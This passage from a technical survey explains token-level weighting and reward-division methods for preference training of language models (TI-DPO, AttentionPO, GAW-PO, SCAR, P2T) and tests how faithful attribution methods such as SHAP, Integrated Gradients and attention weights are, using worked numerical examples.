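| Loss | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Push on the last token of each reply | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Push on every other token | 0.43 | 0.06 |

The push on a token is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to that token's log-probability. With unequal weights, nearly all of the push falls on the last token of each reply, raising its probability in the preferred reply and lowering it in the rejected one. If the token with −0.3 is the "14" in "14 March", the model has become less likely than the reference model to write the correct date, and training on the weighted loss counteracts that. If the token is an exclamation mark, training with the same numbers pushes the model to write more exclamation marks.

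### Gradients and position in TI-DPO

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, take their weights from gradients. (This is a different Yang from the one behind token rewards from rankings.) Each token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, TI-DPO, runs the model over a response up to the last step and takes the largest logit there, $L$, which belongs to the token the model considers most likely to come next. It then computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to each token's embedding $e_i$ and adds up the absolute values of the entries, a sum known as the L1 norm:

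$$I_i = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{i,k}} \right|$$

If the gradient for "14" has the entries 0.3, −0.5 and 0.2, its score is 1.0. Each token's share is its score divided by the total score for the response.

The absolute values discard the direction of the effect, so a token that raises $L$ and one that lowers it can get the same share. $L$ also doesn't measure quality. At the end of a reply, the most likely next token is probably a full stop or an end-of-text marker, and the gradient shows which earlier tokens influence that prediction. TI-DPO computes the shares separately for the preferred and rejected responses, without using the preference label.

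Because gradients are noisy, TI-DPO mixes the shares with a bell curve (a Gaussian) that peaks in the middle of the response:

$$w_t = m\,\frac{I_t}{\sum_j I_j} + (1 - m)\,P_t, \qquad P_t \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t - \mu}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

The center $\mu$ is the middle position, the width $s$ is a quarter of the response's length, and $m$, which was 0.7 in the experiments, sets the mix of gradient shares and curve values. In a five-token response with gradient shares of 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30, the weights would be 0.31, 0.14, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.24, assuming the curve's values add up to one. Yang and colleagues justify the curve with evidence that language models pay too little attention to the middle of long inputs. The curve has a drawback for the clerk, who wanted the refund date to stand out, because it would give the date less weight at the start of a reply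 than in the middle.

The second part of TI-DPO is a triplet loss, which compares three responses instead of two. During training, the model generates a new response, the anchor. With $\rho_t$ for the anchor's log-ratios and the usual superscripts for the pair, the loss is

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_t (\rho_t - \rho_t^{w})^2 - \sum_t (\rho_t - \rho_t^{l})^2 + \alpha\Big)$$

The triplet loss is zero when the anchor is closer to the preferred response than to the rejected one by at least the margin $\alpha$. Suppose each response had a single token, with log-ratios of 0.2 for the anchor, 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the rejected one. The anchor's squared distances to the preferred and rejected responses are 0.09 and 0.01, so the loss is $0.08 + \alpha$ and training pulls the anchor's log-ratio towards the preferred one. The loss compares only log-ratios at matching positions, so two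 replies with quite different meanings could count as close. It is weighted a tenth as much as the weighted DPO loss.

Yang and colleagues tested TI-DPO on three base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, code, truthfulness and instruction following. TI-DPO averaged 62.3, compared with 57.7 for DPO and 61.1 for TIS-DPO. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) came closest, with 62.1. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how far its score is above the group's average. TI-DPO did better than GRPO on code (67.0 versus 64.3) and worse on grade-school mathematics (73.0 versus 75.7).

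TI-DPO's lead over GRPO disappears in the paper's detailed results. The summary table lists three of TI-DPO's six scores about 0.7 too high, and averaging the scores for the individual models instead gives 61.9 for TI-DPO and 62.1 for GRPO. TI-DPO's advantage over DPO is far larger than this discrepancy, but the extra gradient computation roughly doubles the training time.

### Attention from a verdict

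AttentionPO, published in May 2026, uses the model as a judge to find the tokens that matter. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, proceed as follows:

1. They show the starting model a prompt and both responses, without saying which one people preferred, and ask for a one-letter verdict, A or B.
2. They record how much attention the verdict token pays to every token in the two responses, averaged over the attention heads in the last layer.
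3. They swap the order of the responses, repeat the process and average the two sets of numbers. Language models often favor whichever response comes first or second, and the swap evens this out.
4. They rescale the numbers so that they add up to one within each response.

The first token of a response draws 8% to 13% of the attention in the two main models tested, though it usually belongs to a stock opening. AttentionPO therefore resets its share to the average, $1/T$ for a response of $T$ tokens.

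If $a_t$ is a token's final share, its weight in the DPO loss is $T a_t$. The weights in a response then average 1, as in plain DPO, whereas the three weights for the preferred reply in the opening example average 0.4. But the weights within a response vary widely. Preferred responses in one training set averaged 269 tokens, and the most heavily weighted token in each had an average share of 12%. A token with that share in a response of that length counts about 33 times as much as under plain DPO.

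The table shows results for two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, one with only basic training on conversations and the other instruction-tuned by Meta. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages over a response's length, needs no reference model and gives all tokens equal weight. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard figures are win rates in percent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

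| Method | AlpacaEval 2, basic | MT-Bench, basic | Arena-Hard, basic | AlpacaEval 2, tuned | MT-Bench, tuned | Arena-Hard, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.2 | 5.47 | 9.9 | 33.6 | 6.78 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 22.9 | 6.54 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| SimPO | 32.3 | 6.13 | 47.0 | 56.8 | 6.51 | 54.9 |
| TI-DPO | 9.9 | 5.29 | 10.1 | 35.4 | 6.80 | 38.7 |
| AttentionPO | 21.6 | 6.52 | 49.7 | 60.8 | 7.19 | 52.1 |

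AttentionPO beats DPO by 11 or 12 points in two columns, but DPO is slightly ahead in three others. GPT-4 or a reward model chose the preferred responses for training, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results, so neither step involved people.

When Huang and colleagues retrained TI-DPO on their own data, it hardly improved on the starting models, whereas the original paper reported a 4.6-point lead over DPO. They tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and levels of numerical precision, but don't know why it did so poorly. The method is hard to recommend on either set of results because it depends so much on the setup.

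Some evidence suggests that it matters which tokens the attention weights favor. When Huang and colleagues trained the basic model with weights from the instruction-tuned one, its Arena-Hard win rate rose from 49.7% to 58.2%. Weights from the basic model lowered the tuned model's win rate from 52.1% to 45.7%. If the weights were arbitrary, their source should hardly matter, though these changes could also reflect a difference in how sharply the two models concentrate their attention.

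Huang and colleagues also tried asking the tuned model to split each response into phrases and rate their importance from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the text accurately, so only about 10,000 of the 60,000 training pairs were usable. Training for five passes over these pairs gave an Arena-Hard win rate of 61.4%, compared with 52.1% for the attention method, but lower scores on the other two benchmarks. The attention method takes less compute because it needs only two extra runs of the model per pair and no generated ratings.

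### What a penalty would damage

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, October 2026) tries to measure directly what happens when training makes a token less likely, which the token's influence on a prediction or a verdict doesn't show. The paper starts from the problem that a losing reply can contain a correct date, and penalizing that date may also damage the model's ability to write the preferred reply.

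Let $g_t$ be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and $g^+$ the corresponding gradient for the whole preferred response. Penalizing the token moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ in the direction $-g_t$. To a first approximation, this changes the log-probability of the preferred response by

$$-\eta\, \langle g_t, g^+ \rangle$$

where $\langle g_t, g^+ \rangle$ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If it is positive, the penalty on the token also makes the preferred response less likely. If it is negative, the penalty helps the preferred response.

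In practice, Dutulescu and colleagues rescale the parts of $g^+$ so that words the model already predicts confidently still count. They compare each rejected token with its own preferred response and with the average gradient of all preferred responses in the dataset. The larger of the two dot products is the token's score $s_t$, and its weight is

$$w_t = \sigma\left( -\frac{s_t}{\max_j |s_j|} \right)$$

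Suppose the shop's preferred reply promises the refund "by 14 March" and the rejected one says "by 24 March". If the scores in the rejected reply are 4 for "refund", 0 for "by" and −2 for "24", the weights are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. The wrong date gets more than twice the penalty of "refund", which both replies need. A high weight marks a conflict with the preferred reply, but that conflict could come from a harmless difference in wording rather than an error.

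The formula keeps the weight on each rejected token between 0.27 and 0.73, while the weights on preferred tokens stay at 1. Plain DPO gives each rejected token a weight of 1, so GAW-PO reduces the total penalty on rejected responses as well as shifting it between tokens. A run with a weight of 0.5 on every rejected token would separate the two effects.

Computing a separate gradient over billions of parameters for every token would take far too much computation. GAW-PO therefore measures the gradients only in a small set of extra parameters (an adapter) attached to the frozen model, and does this once, before training. Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs. Across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, GAW-PO averaged 0.97 points more than DPO and 0.65 more than the best competing method.

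The difference grew at lower $\beta$, which allows the model to move further from the reference model. DPO's results got much worse, while GAW-PO's continued to improve. This is consistent with DPO damaging behavior that both responses share, but a smaller overall penalty on rejected responses might also make training more stable.

### Dividing a score fairly

Besides weighting the DPO loss, attribution can divide up a reward model's score for reinforcement learning. Suppose a reward model gives the reply "We are very sorry. Your refund will arrive by 14 March." a score of 6. It gives the first sentence alone a 1, the second sentence alone a 3, and an empty reply a 0.

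Deleting the apology lowers the score by 3, and deleting the date sentence lowers it by 5. These credits add up to 8, which is more than the reply earned, because the two sentences are worth more together than apart and each deletion counts that bonus in full. Shapley values avoid the double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Each sentence gets the amount it adds to the score when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining:

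| Order of joining | Credit for the apology | Credit for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Apology first | 1 | 5 |
| Date first | 3 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 4 |

For $N$ pieces of text, with $v(S)$ as the score of a subset $S$, the Shapley value of piece $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!}\, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The sum runs over all subsets $S$ that don't contain $i$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the pieces in $S$ come before $i$. Shapley values are the only way of dividing the score that has four properties. The credits add up to the full score. Two pieces that contribute equally get equal credit, and a piece that never changes the score gets none. If two scoring functions are added together, each piece's credit is the sum of its credits under the two functions.

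*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these credits as rewards in RLHF. It assigns each piece of text's Shapley value to the last token of that piece, so the 2 for the apology would arrive at the end of the first sentence and the 4 at the end of the second. The method distributes an adjustable share $\alpha$ of the score this way and gives the remaining $1 - \alpha$ at the end of the reply, as usual.

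The main obstacle is that the number of subsets doubles with every extra piece, so twenty pieces have more than a million. SCAR therefore treats single tokens as pieces only in very short responses, and uses grammatical phrases or whole sentences in longer ones. It also arranges the pieces in groups and, when scoring a piece, adds or removes each of the other groups as a whole, an approximation known as the Owen value.

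To score a subset of the pieces, SCAR leaves blanks where the missing ones were, but a reward model trained on complete responses may score such fragments unreliably. Cao and colleagues say it would be better to fill the gaps with new text from the language model and average the scores, but this would take far more computation. On sentiment control, summarization and instruction following, SCAR learned faster and reached higher reward scores than both ordinary RLHF and a method that divides rewards by attention. These results show that SCAR is better at raising the reward, but not that readers prefer its text.

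### Credits from a simple stand-in model

SHAP and LIME are general tools for explaining a model's output. Both hide random selections of tokens, record how the output changes, and fit a simple formula in which each token adds or subtracts a fixed amount. When fitting the formula, LIME gives more influence to altered texts that resemble the original, while SHAP sets each text's influence so that the fitted amounts approximate Shapley values.

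*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a softmax to turn these amounts into positive shares of the reward. Three tokens with SHAP amounts of 2, 0 and −1 would get shares of 84%, 11% and 4%. The last token lowered the score, but it still gets 4% of the reward if the reply's score is positive. The softmax preserves the order of the SHAP amounts but removes the distinction between weak and harmful contributions.

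They then mix the divided reward with the original single reward, choosing the proportions by Bayesian optimization, which picks each new setting to try based on earlier results. The search ran 25 short training trials with 80 prompts each. The table compares models trained on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpfulness, and on UltraFeedback. The win rates are against the model before RLHF, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The MT-Bench scores are for the UltraFeedback models.

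| Reward | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, UltraFeedback | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 48.7% | 57.6% | 7.17 |
| Divided by attention | 51.4% | 61.4% | 7.28 |
| Divided by SHAP | 54.0% | 53.8% | 7.81 |
| Divided by LIME | 54.4% | 59.2% | 7.28 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned mix | 56.3% | 64.8% | 7.61 |

Koo and colleagues did not expect a large gain from SHAP or LIME alone, since dividing the reward is meant to speed up learning without changing its goal. The results are inconsistent, with SHAP alone getting the best MT-Bench score but the worst win rate on UltraFeedback. The tuned mix does well throughout, but it benefited from a search that the single-score model did not get. It was one of six tuned combinations, and the other five had UltraFeedback win rates from 51% to 61%.

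### One gradient instead of many deletions

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called P2T to mathematical reasoning, where process reward models already exist. (This is not the group that paid workers to mark mistakes.) A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and P2T spreads that score over the step's tokens without training another model.

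A token's influence is the change in the step's score when a padding token, a filler that practically never appears inside an answer, takes its place. Measuring this directly would require running the reward model once per token. P2T estimates all the influences at once from a single gradient:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

where $R$ is the step's score, $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $e_\varnothing$ is the padding token's. If the gradient has entries 2 and −1 and the embeddings differ by 0.3 and 0.1, the estimated influence is 0.5. TI-DPO also uses gradients with respect to embeddings, but there the output is the model's next-token logit. P2T uses a score for the quality of the reasoning, which is closer to what the training is for. The estimate assumes that the score changes along a straight line between the two embeddings, and replacing a whole word may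 be too large a change for that.

P2T then ignores the sign of the influence. Each token's reward is

$$r_i = R + \eta\, w_i R, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

with $\eta = 0.5$. Suppose the step "17 + 25 = 32" gets a score of −1, and the wrong result, "32", has 60% of the total influence. Its reward is −1.3. A token with 10% of the influence gets −1.05, so even a blameless "17" takes most of the penalty. Wu and colleagues keep the full score for every token because the estimated influences are noisy. They also tried a version that uses the signs, but it did worse.

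They added these rewards to GRPO and trained several models. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy was 28.8% with GRPO alone and 40.3% with P2T. Its average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 53.8%, and the average for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 26.4% to 35.8%. GRPO alone used only the correctness of each final answer, while P2T also used judgments from a separately trained process reward model. The gains therefore measure the combined effect of those judgments and the attribution.

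### Redistribution and reweighting

A method that divides a fixed reward among tokens can leave the goal of training unchanged, while a method that puts unequal weights on log-ratios changes it. Written token by token, the quantity that RLHF maximizes for a model $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \left[ \sum_t r_t - \beta \sum_t \rho_t \right]$$

This formula depends only on the sum of the token rewards. If the token rewards for every possible response add up to its original score, $J(\pi)$ is unchanged for every model, so the best model is also unchanged. For example, the apology and the date can split their 6 points as 2 and 4 or as 5 and 1, and the reply still scores higher than any reply with a total of 5.5.

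This argument holds only if the rewards add up exactly. Shapley values do, and so do the softmax shares if the undivided part of the reward is given only once. P2T's rewards don't add up to the step's score, because every token receives that full score plus an extra amount. P2T also adds a new goal. GRPO on its own discourages every token in a solution with a wrong final answer, but with P2T, tokens in a step that the process reward model scores highly can still be encouraged.

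The argument also requires that early and late rewards count equally and that the drift penalty stay the same. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later counts only 37% as much, so moving rewards earlier would favor replies whose rewards come early. Cao et al. and Koo et al. set the factor to 1.

Even then, the training algorithm may not follow $J(\pi)$ exactly. PPO credits a token only with rewards that arrive from that point on. This is normally harmless because later words can't change earlier rewards, but with Shapley values they can. Suppose the model has written "We are very sorry." and is choosing between the plain date sentence and "We are sorry, and your refund will arrive by 14 March." The reward model gives the second version 5 on its own, because it contains an apology, but only 5.5 after the first apology, because it is repetitive.

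| Second sentence | Score of the full reply | Shapley credit for the first sentence | Shapley credit for the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain date | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Repeated apology and date | 5.5 | 0.75 | 4.75 |

The plain version makes the better reply, but the repetitive one earns more credit for the second sentence. It takes that credit from the first sentence, and PPO leaves out this loss when it evaluates the second. Giving part of the score at the end helps, and in this example the better reply wins if SCAR's $\alpha$ is below 0.4. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' theorem that SCAR preserves the best policy. The theorem concerns the best possible policy for the total reward, and an algorithm that drops part of the total may not find that policy.

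A safer way to divide the score is to give each sentence the amount it adds when the model writes it. The second sentence then gets 5 in the plain version and 4.5 in the repetitive one, so the plain version correctly ranks higher. This method is called potential-based reward shaping, and the sentence-by-sentence toxicity rewards in the GPT-2 experiment had this form. In general, it adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each token, where $\Phi$ is some function of the text so far. Over a whole reply, the intermediate terms cancel. Koo and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME rewards fit this form, but credits computed from a finished reply also depend on later words.

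Token weights in the DPO loss do not have to preserve a fixed total. In the opening example, the model has a margin of 0.3 with equal weights and −0.33 with unequal ones. A second model, with log-ratios of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.3 for the preferred reply and 0.1 and 0 for the rejected one, has a margin of 0 with equal weights and 0.27 with the unequal ones. On this pair, the first model therefore has the lower loss under plain DPO and the second has the lower loss under weighted DPO, so the weights change which model training favors. The exception is giving every token the same weight, which is equivalent to changing $\beta$.

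Weights also affect how far the model moves. If two replies differ in a single word and people prefer the first 73% of the time, plain DPO with $\beta = 1$ reaches its lowest loss when the log-ratios of the two words differ by 1. With a weight of 0.5 on both words, they have to differ by 2. So a low weight makes each step smaller but leads to a larger total change if training runs long enough. Huang and colleagues describe the same effect in AttentionPO as a safeguard, because it keeps the model closer to the reference on heavily weighted tokens, where exploiting flaws in the reward would gain the most.

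When tokens are weighted, DPO's formula no longer gives the exact best model. The formula relies on the log-ratios of the tokens adding up to the log-ratio of the whole response, and a weighted sum doesn't correspond to the probability of any response the model would write. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a limit on how far their solution can be from the true optimum. The limit is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the largest amount by which any weight differs from 1, so it is tight only when all the weights are close to 1. If a token counts 33 times as much as usual, $\delta$ is 32. With responses of 269 tokens, the limit is then about 19 even if no log-ratio exceeds 0.01, although the distance it applies to can never be more than 1. TI-DPO's proofs of superiority assume that the weights already fall on the right tokens.

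## Do the weights find the tokens that matter?

Weights computed by attribution can go wrong in two ways. The attribution may describe the model incorrectly, for example by giving the token "14" a tiny share in a prediction that depends on it. Or it may describe the model correctly but explain the wrong output. For example, an accurate account of why the model ended a reply with a full stop does little to explain why customers like the reply.

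### A score for what?

TI-DPO has the second problem, because its gradients measure how much each token affects the model's confidence in a next token. Yang and colleagues call a token critical if it strongly affects the reward, but the calculation doesn't use a reward. Even perfectly accurate gradients wouldn't directly show which words people liked.

The published examples look better than this suggests. One prompt asks what to do about a headache. In the preferred reply, "promptly" has a weight of 1.00, "seek" 0.93 and "medical" 0.87, while "it" and "is" have 0.03 each. In the rejected reply, "casually" has 1.00 and "painkillers" 0.91. A doctor might well underline the same words. But there are only three such examples, and sensible-looking weights don't show that the model's behavior or anyone's preference depended on those words.

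Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution score has no definite meaning until someone specifies five things:

- the number it explains, such as a logit, a probability or a loss;
- what stays fixed during the calculation;
- the output in question;
- the process that generates the text;
- which tokens can receive a share.

TI-DPO assigns weights only to tokens in the response, based on how much each contributes to the largest logit for the token that would come next. AttentionPO instead bases its weights on a verdict on two responses, and SCAR on a reward model's score. Both are more closely related to a preference than TI-DPO's logit is.

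A seemingly minor choice, such as whether to explain a token's logit or its log-probability, can change which prompt tokens appear to matter. Nguyen compared these two options on 120 factual questions with OLMoE, an open language model, using Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients in steps from a blank input to the real one. The two resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had a rank correlation of only 0.57 and shared, on average, three of their top five tokens. The rankings differ because the log-probability also depends on the logits of all the competing tokens. TI-DPO's weights would probably change too if they were based on the log-probability of the same next token.

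The shares also depend on which tokens are eligible to receive them. When all earlier tokens were eligible, the model's own answer so far received 29% of the total and the question 25%. Concluding from this that the question mattered less than the model's own words would be what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict that an adjective comes next, but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". If the shop's model writes "24 March", a large share for "will arrive by" may only explain why a date came next. To find out why it was the wrong date, the clerk would need to hold the reply so far fixed and divide the credit among the tokens in the prompt.

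### What the proofs assume

Yang and colleagues support TI-DPO with a lemma and two theorems. Lemma 1 assumes that a few important tokens carry the preference signal, while every other token adds independent noise with variance $\nu$. Plain DPO gives all of these unimportant tokens a weight of 1. If $N$ is the set of them, the total noise variance is $|N|\nu$. With weights $w_t$ it becomes

$$\nu \sum_{t \in N} w_t^2$$

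which is smaller whenever the weights are below 1. This is correct, but the gradients play no part in it. Random weights between 0 and 1 would satisfy the lemma equally well. With 100 unimportant tokens at a weight of 0.5, for instance, the variance drops from $100\nu$ to $25\nu$. If the important tokens also have a weight of 0.5, the signal shrinks by half, and so does the standard deviation of the noise. The signal is then no easier to detect than before.

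The argument for Theorem 2, that TI-DPO has a lower expected loss than DPO, relies on the lemma. The DPO loss curves upward, so for a given average margin, less random variation means a lower average loss. This works only if the average margin stays the same, which the theorem assumes by taking both estimates of the margin to be unbiased. But reweighting usually changes the margin, as when unequal weights turned 0.30 into −0.33. Halving all the weights would reduce an average margin of 2 to 1, which with $\beta = 1$ raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31 even without noise. Even if TI-DPO did have a lower expected loss, that wouldn't show that its replies are better, because the two methods minimize different losses.

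According to Theorem 3, TI-DPO's best model gets a higher true reward than DPO's for the same total drift from the reference model. The argument is that some of DPO's drift occurs on tokens that don't affect the reward, while nearly all of TI-DPO's occurs on tokens that do. But the proof assumes that the weights are close to zero on all the unimportant tokens, which is what needs to be shown. If the weights were high on the wrong tokens, the same reasoning would favor DPO.

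TI-DPO's position curve makes the assumption harder to believe because it favors the middle of a response regardless of which words are there. A small weight also doesn't keep a token's probability fixed, since it can lead to a larger total change over a long training run.

### Gradients or position?

An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a method at a time, gives more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues ran one on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. All the trained versions below include the triplet loss.

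| Weights | Instructions | Reliability | Reasoning | Code | Math | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.5 | 76.8 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 77.7 | 63.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 78.0 | 28.0 | 28.5 | 77.8 | 63.7 |
| Uniform | 58.0 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 29.0 | 78.2 | 64.0 |
| Gradients only | 60.0 | 82.5 | 32.7 | 31.5 | 79.7 | 64.5 |
| Gradients and position curve | 63.5 | 86.8 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 80.7 | 65.4 |

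Random weights do worse than uniform ones in every column and gradients do better, so poorly placed weights seem to hurt performance. On instruction following, gradients add 2.0 points to the uniform score, and the position curve adds another 3.5. The curve also adds more than the gradients on reliability and general knowledge, but less on reasoning, code and math. Removing the triplet loss from the full method lowers the instruction score to 60.5, so it contributes about as much as the curve, though it has nothing to do with finding important tokens in this sense.

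A second experiment varied the mix from position alone to gradients alone, with scores on a different scale. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, position alone scored 80.8, gradients alone 81.0, and the best mixture 82.0. On grade-school math, the three scores were 79.8, 80.2 and 81.0. The position formula, which ignores the words in a response, came within half a point of the gradients on both tests. The mixture may do better because each part carries information that the other lacks, or just because blending in a smooth curve evens out extreme gradients. Mixing the gradients with uniform weights instead of a curve would help separate these explanations.

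Yang and colleagues also tested whether token weights correlate with correct answers. For each of 100 questions from each of six tasks, they averaged the five highest token weights and compared this average with whether the model's answer was right. The correlations ranged from 0.18 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 0.35 on code. Squared, these correlations mean that the weights account for 3% to 12% of the variation in correctness. With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.18 is just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

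Across the tasks, they found a correlation of 0.65 between the median weight and TI-DPO's gain over DPO. They attribute the higher figure to the large differences between tasks in both weights and gains. Questions within a task have similar weights, and differences in prompts, difficulty and token gradients add noise. They conclude that token importance is only one of the things that affect whether an answer is right.

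That is reasonable, but the 0.65 is computed from only six points, and a correlation that large would appear by chance about one time in six. Two of the gains also differ from those in the paper's main results. For grade-school math and graduate-level science, the correlation uses gains of 4.7 and 5.0 points, while the main results imply 3.7 and 2.0. Using the gains from the main results would raise the correlation to about 0.87, which would favor TI-DPO more. Still, truthfulness and instruction following differ from math and science in many ways besides their token weights. Both correlations test only whether high weights went along with good results, not whether the highest weights were on the right words.

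### Deleting and replacing words

The simplest check on whether an attribution is faithful is to delete the tokens it ranks highest and run the model again. If they matter, the output should change more than it does after deleting the same number of random tokens. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measure the change as a drop in log-probability,

$$\log P(Y \mid X) - \log P(Y \mid X_{-k})$$

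where $Y$ is the generated text, $X$ is the input, and $X_{-k}$ is the input without the $k$ highest-scoring pieces. In the clerk's example, where deleting the date took the probability of "14" from 90% to 5%, the drop is 2.9. For deleting "order", it is about 0.01.

This tests only the top of a ranking. To test all the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also delete many random selections of pieces. Each time, they add up the attribution scores of the remaining pieces and compare the total with the model's actual probability of writing $Y$. If the scores are faithful, $Y$ should tend to be more probable when the total is higher.

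Replacing a word tests something slightly different from deleting it. Suppose a reward model gives the clerk's reply a score of 6. The score drops to 4 without the date, but stays at 6 if "24 March" replaces "14 March". The score evidently depends on having a date, but not on whether the date is right. An attribution based on deletion would give the date a large share of the score without revealing this. Replacement also keeps the sentence grammatical, whereas deletion may leave a fragment unlike anything in the model's training data. But someone has to choose the replacement, and a less careful choice than "24 March" could miss the problem.

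Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount two findings from 2019 that cast doubt on attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace found that the weights often disagreed with gradients and could often be changed without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found that attention weights predicted the effect of setting those weights to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a large attention weight means a large influence without checking. But neither finding shows that attention is irrelevant, because the original attention pattern could still have produced the output even if another pattern would have led to the same one.

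AT2, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, does the checking in advance. It learns a coefficient for each attention head from 2,000 examples, each with 32 random deletions, then scores a new input as a weighted sum of the heads' attention. Some heads are much more useful than others. In a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, one head picked out the distances 27, 21 and 25, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

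On summaries, question answering and reasoning, AT2 predicted the effects of deletion about as well as methods that needed many new deletions for each input. It consistently beat a plain average over all attention heads, which was very inaccurate for one of the models. It also beat a gradient method that, like TI-DPO, adds up absolute values. These comparisons don't directly cover TI-DPO, which explains a different output, or AttentionPO, which averages attention only over the last layer and only from a verdict. But they show that averages and absolute gradients need testing on each model. One test for AttentionPO could be to delete the most heavily weighted phrases and see whether the verdict changes. Even a perfect result would only show what the model's verdict depends on, and the model may judge replies differently from customers.

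### Same attribution, opposite behavior

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't reliably show whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. The proof covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline set of inputs. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own effect.

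Suppose two reward models score replies based only on the number of apologies, and the baseline contains equal numbers of replies with zero, one, two and three apologies.

| Apologies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Model B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For a reply with two apologies, both models give a score of 4, which is 1 above average. Since nothing else affects the score, any complete attribution method assigns the apologies +1 in total for both models. But a third apology would raise model A's score to 6 and lower model B's to 1, a difference that the attribution doesn't show.

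Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviors near an input, as long as the models can be reasonably complex, as neural networks can. Any rule that uses the attribution to choose between the behaviors therefore does no better than guessing in the worst case. If the rule is right at least 70% of the time for models with one behavior, it is right at most 30% of the time for some models with the other.

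Worst cases may be rare, so they also tested trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether small changes to the feature mattered. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on tables, but were also close to chance on images.

Given these results, if SHAP gives an apology a positive share of the reward, it doesn't follow that more apologizing would increase the reward. The same objection applies to SCAR's credits, since they are based on Shapley values. But the theorem doesn't show that Shapley values divide a score unfairly, or that training on the credits can't work. It also concerns features that vary over a range, so it doesn't directly cover the effect of deleting a token, which is either present or absent. Shapley values can still be misleading there,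 as with the apology that had a credit of 2 although deleting it lowered the score by 3.

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, since they correctly indicate whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. This does little to help TI-DPO, because changing "14" to "24" is a large step between two embeddings, and TI-DPO also discards the sign of every gradient entry. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then answering it by running the model on many altered inputs, which amounts to a deletion or replacement test.

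Nguyen's experiments suggest that completeness isn't necessary for a useful ranking either. OLMoE sends each token through a few of many expert blocks, and the choice of experts can switch abruptly as Integrated Gradients moves from the blank input to the real one, which makes the method miss some of the change in output. Even with 200 steps, the scores failed to account for a median of 47% of the change. Yet deleting tokens in the order of their scores had more effect than deleting them in random order, a weak baseline, for 91% of the outputs tested. Adding tokens back in that order beat random order for 78%. The size of the missing part was only weakly related to how well a ranking did on these tests.

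### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

Yang and colleagues think visible weights have a safety benefit. If the preference data contain a stereotype, they expect TI-DPO to give high weights to the biased words, which would expose the source of the bias. They don't test this, and it doesn't follow from the method, since a biased pronoun may have little influence on the model's confidence in its next-token prediction.

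The closest test of the general idea used images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to use shortcuts. In one case, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so the model could use the tag instead of the bones. They confirmed that a model relied on a shortcut by adding it to other images and checking that the prediction usually changed to match.

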